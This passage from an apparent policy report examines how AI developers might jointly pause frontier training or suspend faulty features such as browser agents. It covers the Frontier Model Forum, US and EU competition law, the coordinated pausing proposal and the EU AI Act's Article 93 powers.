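More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a joint open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan reports that both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

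The letter may have made the August pauses easier to announce, though some people in the industry credited it with the pauses themselves. The incidents had prompted the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already halted their riskiest tests in July. The signatories also asked for a mechanism that did not yet exist and did not promise to stop anything themselves.

Before the summer, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause in training, according to a summary from Fudan University. In August it distinguished a company's decisions about its own pace from industry-wide arrangements, which it said would need government involvement and a way to verify compliance. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would act if capabilities outpaced safety. He still expected new models soon, and said OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model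 training would affect later releases.

Verification matters because outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from an ordinary delay. 刘 reports that some readers asked what evidence would show that OpenAI had finished its security work, and others suspected that companies might blame safety when a training run went badly. OpenAI was also under pressure to grow, as its revenue reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

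On 30 November, Amodei announced a further slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Incidents had prompted the summer's pauses, but Amodei said none had prompted this delay. It is still one company's decision about its own models, and it leaves the agents already in Anthropic's products switched on.

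### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The main standing channel between these companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about safety and security.

The agreement lets members share information about three things: vulnerabilities, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems; and capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to the public or to national security.

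This kind of information-sharing would have suited the fault in ChatGPT browsing, or a prompt injection that works on several companies' browser agents. OpenAI could describe the attack privately to Google and Anthropic, and each could test its own product. The published terms don't commit members to switching anything off, set a deadline for responding, or arrange for members to withdraw a feature at the same time. A member that receives a warning can patch its product, suspend the feature or do nothing.

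The Forum could therefore help companies that receive a warning detect a fault sooner. It would do less to speed up the decision that follows, which seems to have taken months in the case of Claude Dispatch. It also depends on the company that first finds a fault telling the others, which that company may be slow to do if the fault would embarrass it.

### Where competition law draws the line

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic both read about the same attack on browser agents and each switched off its own agent that afternoon, neither would break this law unless they had agreed to do so, even if each guessed what the other would do. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit under section 1 must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just parallel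 conduct.

If the two companies instead hold a call and agree to switch off their agents until Monday, they have made an agreement about what to sell. A court would usually weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is a close precedent. Dentists had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would make poor decisions about treatment if they relied on X-rays alone. The Supreme Court described the refusal as an agreement to withhold "a particular service" that customers wanted, and ruled against the dentists.

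A safety rationale doesn't automatically make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could argue that their case is different. The engineers wanted to avoid price competition permanently, whereas a three-day suspension of a browser agent that leaks passwords would protect its users, and the companies could still compete to repair it. That argument is reasonable, but a company's lawyers would have to become confident in it within hours.

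European Union law reaches further, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching a formal agreement. If one developer privately tells another that it will suspend its agent tomorrow, and the other takes this into account, regulators might see a concerted practice. Parallel conduct alone is lawful. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

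Article 101 can also exempt agreements that improve products or promote technical progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable, and the agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A narrow, temporary suspension might qualify. The companies would have to assess this themselves and defend their assessment if regulators disagreed.

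Regulators have grounds for suspicion when competitors make technical decisions together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could misuse talks about safety in the same way, for instance by agreeing that none of them will offer a costly safeguard.

Developers can reduce the legal risk by sharing the technical details of a fault and letting each recipient decide alone how to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement broadly works this way. Public announcements are usually, but not always, safer than private messages. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the advertising company Valassis, which had used a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. Amodei's announcement of what Anthropic would do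 is easier to defend than an offer to switch off a product if OpenAI did the same.

The employees' letter raises less difficulty because, under a doctrine the Supreme Court set out in 1961, competitors may jointly ask the US government to act, even if the action they want would limit competition. The government can also sponsor cooperation itself under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it supervise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But setting up an agreement involves formal steps that would be hard to complete during an emergency.

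### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for developers to stop together is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause related work.
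4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety measures in place.
5. They resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree beforehand on when they would all pause. They could also hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, and agree to pause if any model failed. Finally, a law could require both the tests and the pauses.

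A simple example shows what an agreement could add. Suppose two developers sell similar browser agents and discover the same flaw. Switching off its agent for a week costs a developer 100 in lost sales. If its rival leaves its own agent on, the developer loses another 40 in customers to the rival, which gains that 40. Leaving the agent on costs a developer 120 in expected damage from attacks.

| Cost to one developer | Rival stays on | Rival switches off |
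|---|---|---|
| Stays on | 120 | 80 |
| Switches off | 140 | 100 |

Whatever its rival does, each developer loses 20 less by keeping the feature on. Both therefore keep it on and lose 120 each, although they would lose only 100 each if both switched it off. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to switch off isn't enough alone, because each developer would lose 20 less by breaking it. They need an auditor who can check, or a penalty of more than 20.

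An agreement changes the outcome only when the expected damage is between 100 and 140. Above 140, each developer would switch off its agent without an agreement, and below 100, neither would gain from a joint suspension. But the developers count only damage they expect to pay for, so if most of the damage falls on other people, a joint suspension could benefit the public even when neither company wants one.

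Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but treat competition law as a major obstacle. The voluntary version carries the least legal risk because each developer decides for itself, but it relies on public pressure, which is the weakest form of enforcement. An agreement to pause, with or without a shared auditor, is the kind of contact between competitors that Article 101 and the Sherman Act address. A legal requirement would avoid most of this problem because the companies would be obeying a public rule.

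In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined forms of cooperation on AI safety under EU competition law, and argued that companies could reconcile such cooperation with the law if they planned for the conflict in advance. For a feature suspension, that would mean deciding before any emergency which faults justify one, how long it can last and who may see commercially sensitive information.

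Other critics object to pauses in general. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers need access to advanced models, that progress could jump when a pause ended, and that development might move to less careful places. These objections are stronger against a long halt to training than against suspending a browser agent, which researchers can keep studying while customers can't use it. The last objection still partly applies, because some customers would switch to a developer outside the scheme, and that developer might be less careful.

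The scheme would also need changes before it could cover deployed features. It is triggered by a failed test for a dangerous capability, but in the earlier cases developers usually withdrew or narrowed features because of a fault in the surrounding software or a dispute with someone outside the company. Two browser agents may use equally capable models and have different faults. If every developer had to switch off its agent whenever one agent failed, companies that had built theirs well would be penalized, so under a fair scheme each developer would first test its own agent for the same fault.

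### An order from a public authority

Rival companies don't need to agree with each other if a government orders them to act. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission such a power over general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

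The Act describes these as requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but not this power. The Commission does not appear to have announced any withdrawal or recall under this power.

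Under Article 93, the Commission addresses each provider separately, so stopping five companies' browser agents would take five requests. Before demanding measures against a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), it must evaluate the model and find serious and well-supported cause for concern. The provider then normally has at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. It can also negotiate with a provider and make the provider's own promises binding.

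It is less clear whether the Commission can use this power against a single feature. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to the model, while a browser or an email connection is normally part of the product built around it. Withdrawing the model would remove the feature along with everything else. The Commission would probably do better to use its power to demand measures that reduce a systemic risk. The Act lists the tools a model can use among the criteria for identifying such risks, so the Commission could plausibly ask a provider to disconnect one, though no court has tested that reading.

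Another part of the Act applies directly to products. When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office has a market regulator's powers over the product. If the product presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, a regulator can require the company to correct it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. Switching off a faulty browser agent while leaving the chatbot running could count as a correction. This comes closest to a legal power over one feature, but the regulator would still have to show which rule the feature broke.

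Other laws have already forced a company to act faster. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI's processing of Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The authority did not need OpenAI's rivals to agree, but its order did not apply to them. OpenAI also withdrew the entire product rather than a single feature.

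The United States has no equivalent of Article 93, although its June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models took effect within hours. President Trump has shown little interest in slowing the whole industry. In late September, during OpenAI's pause, he told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to AsiaOne.
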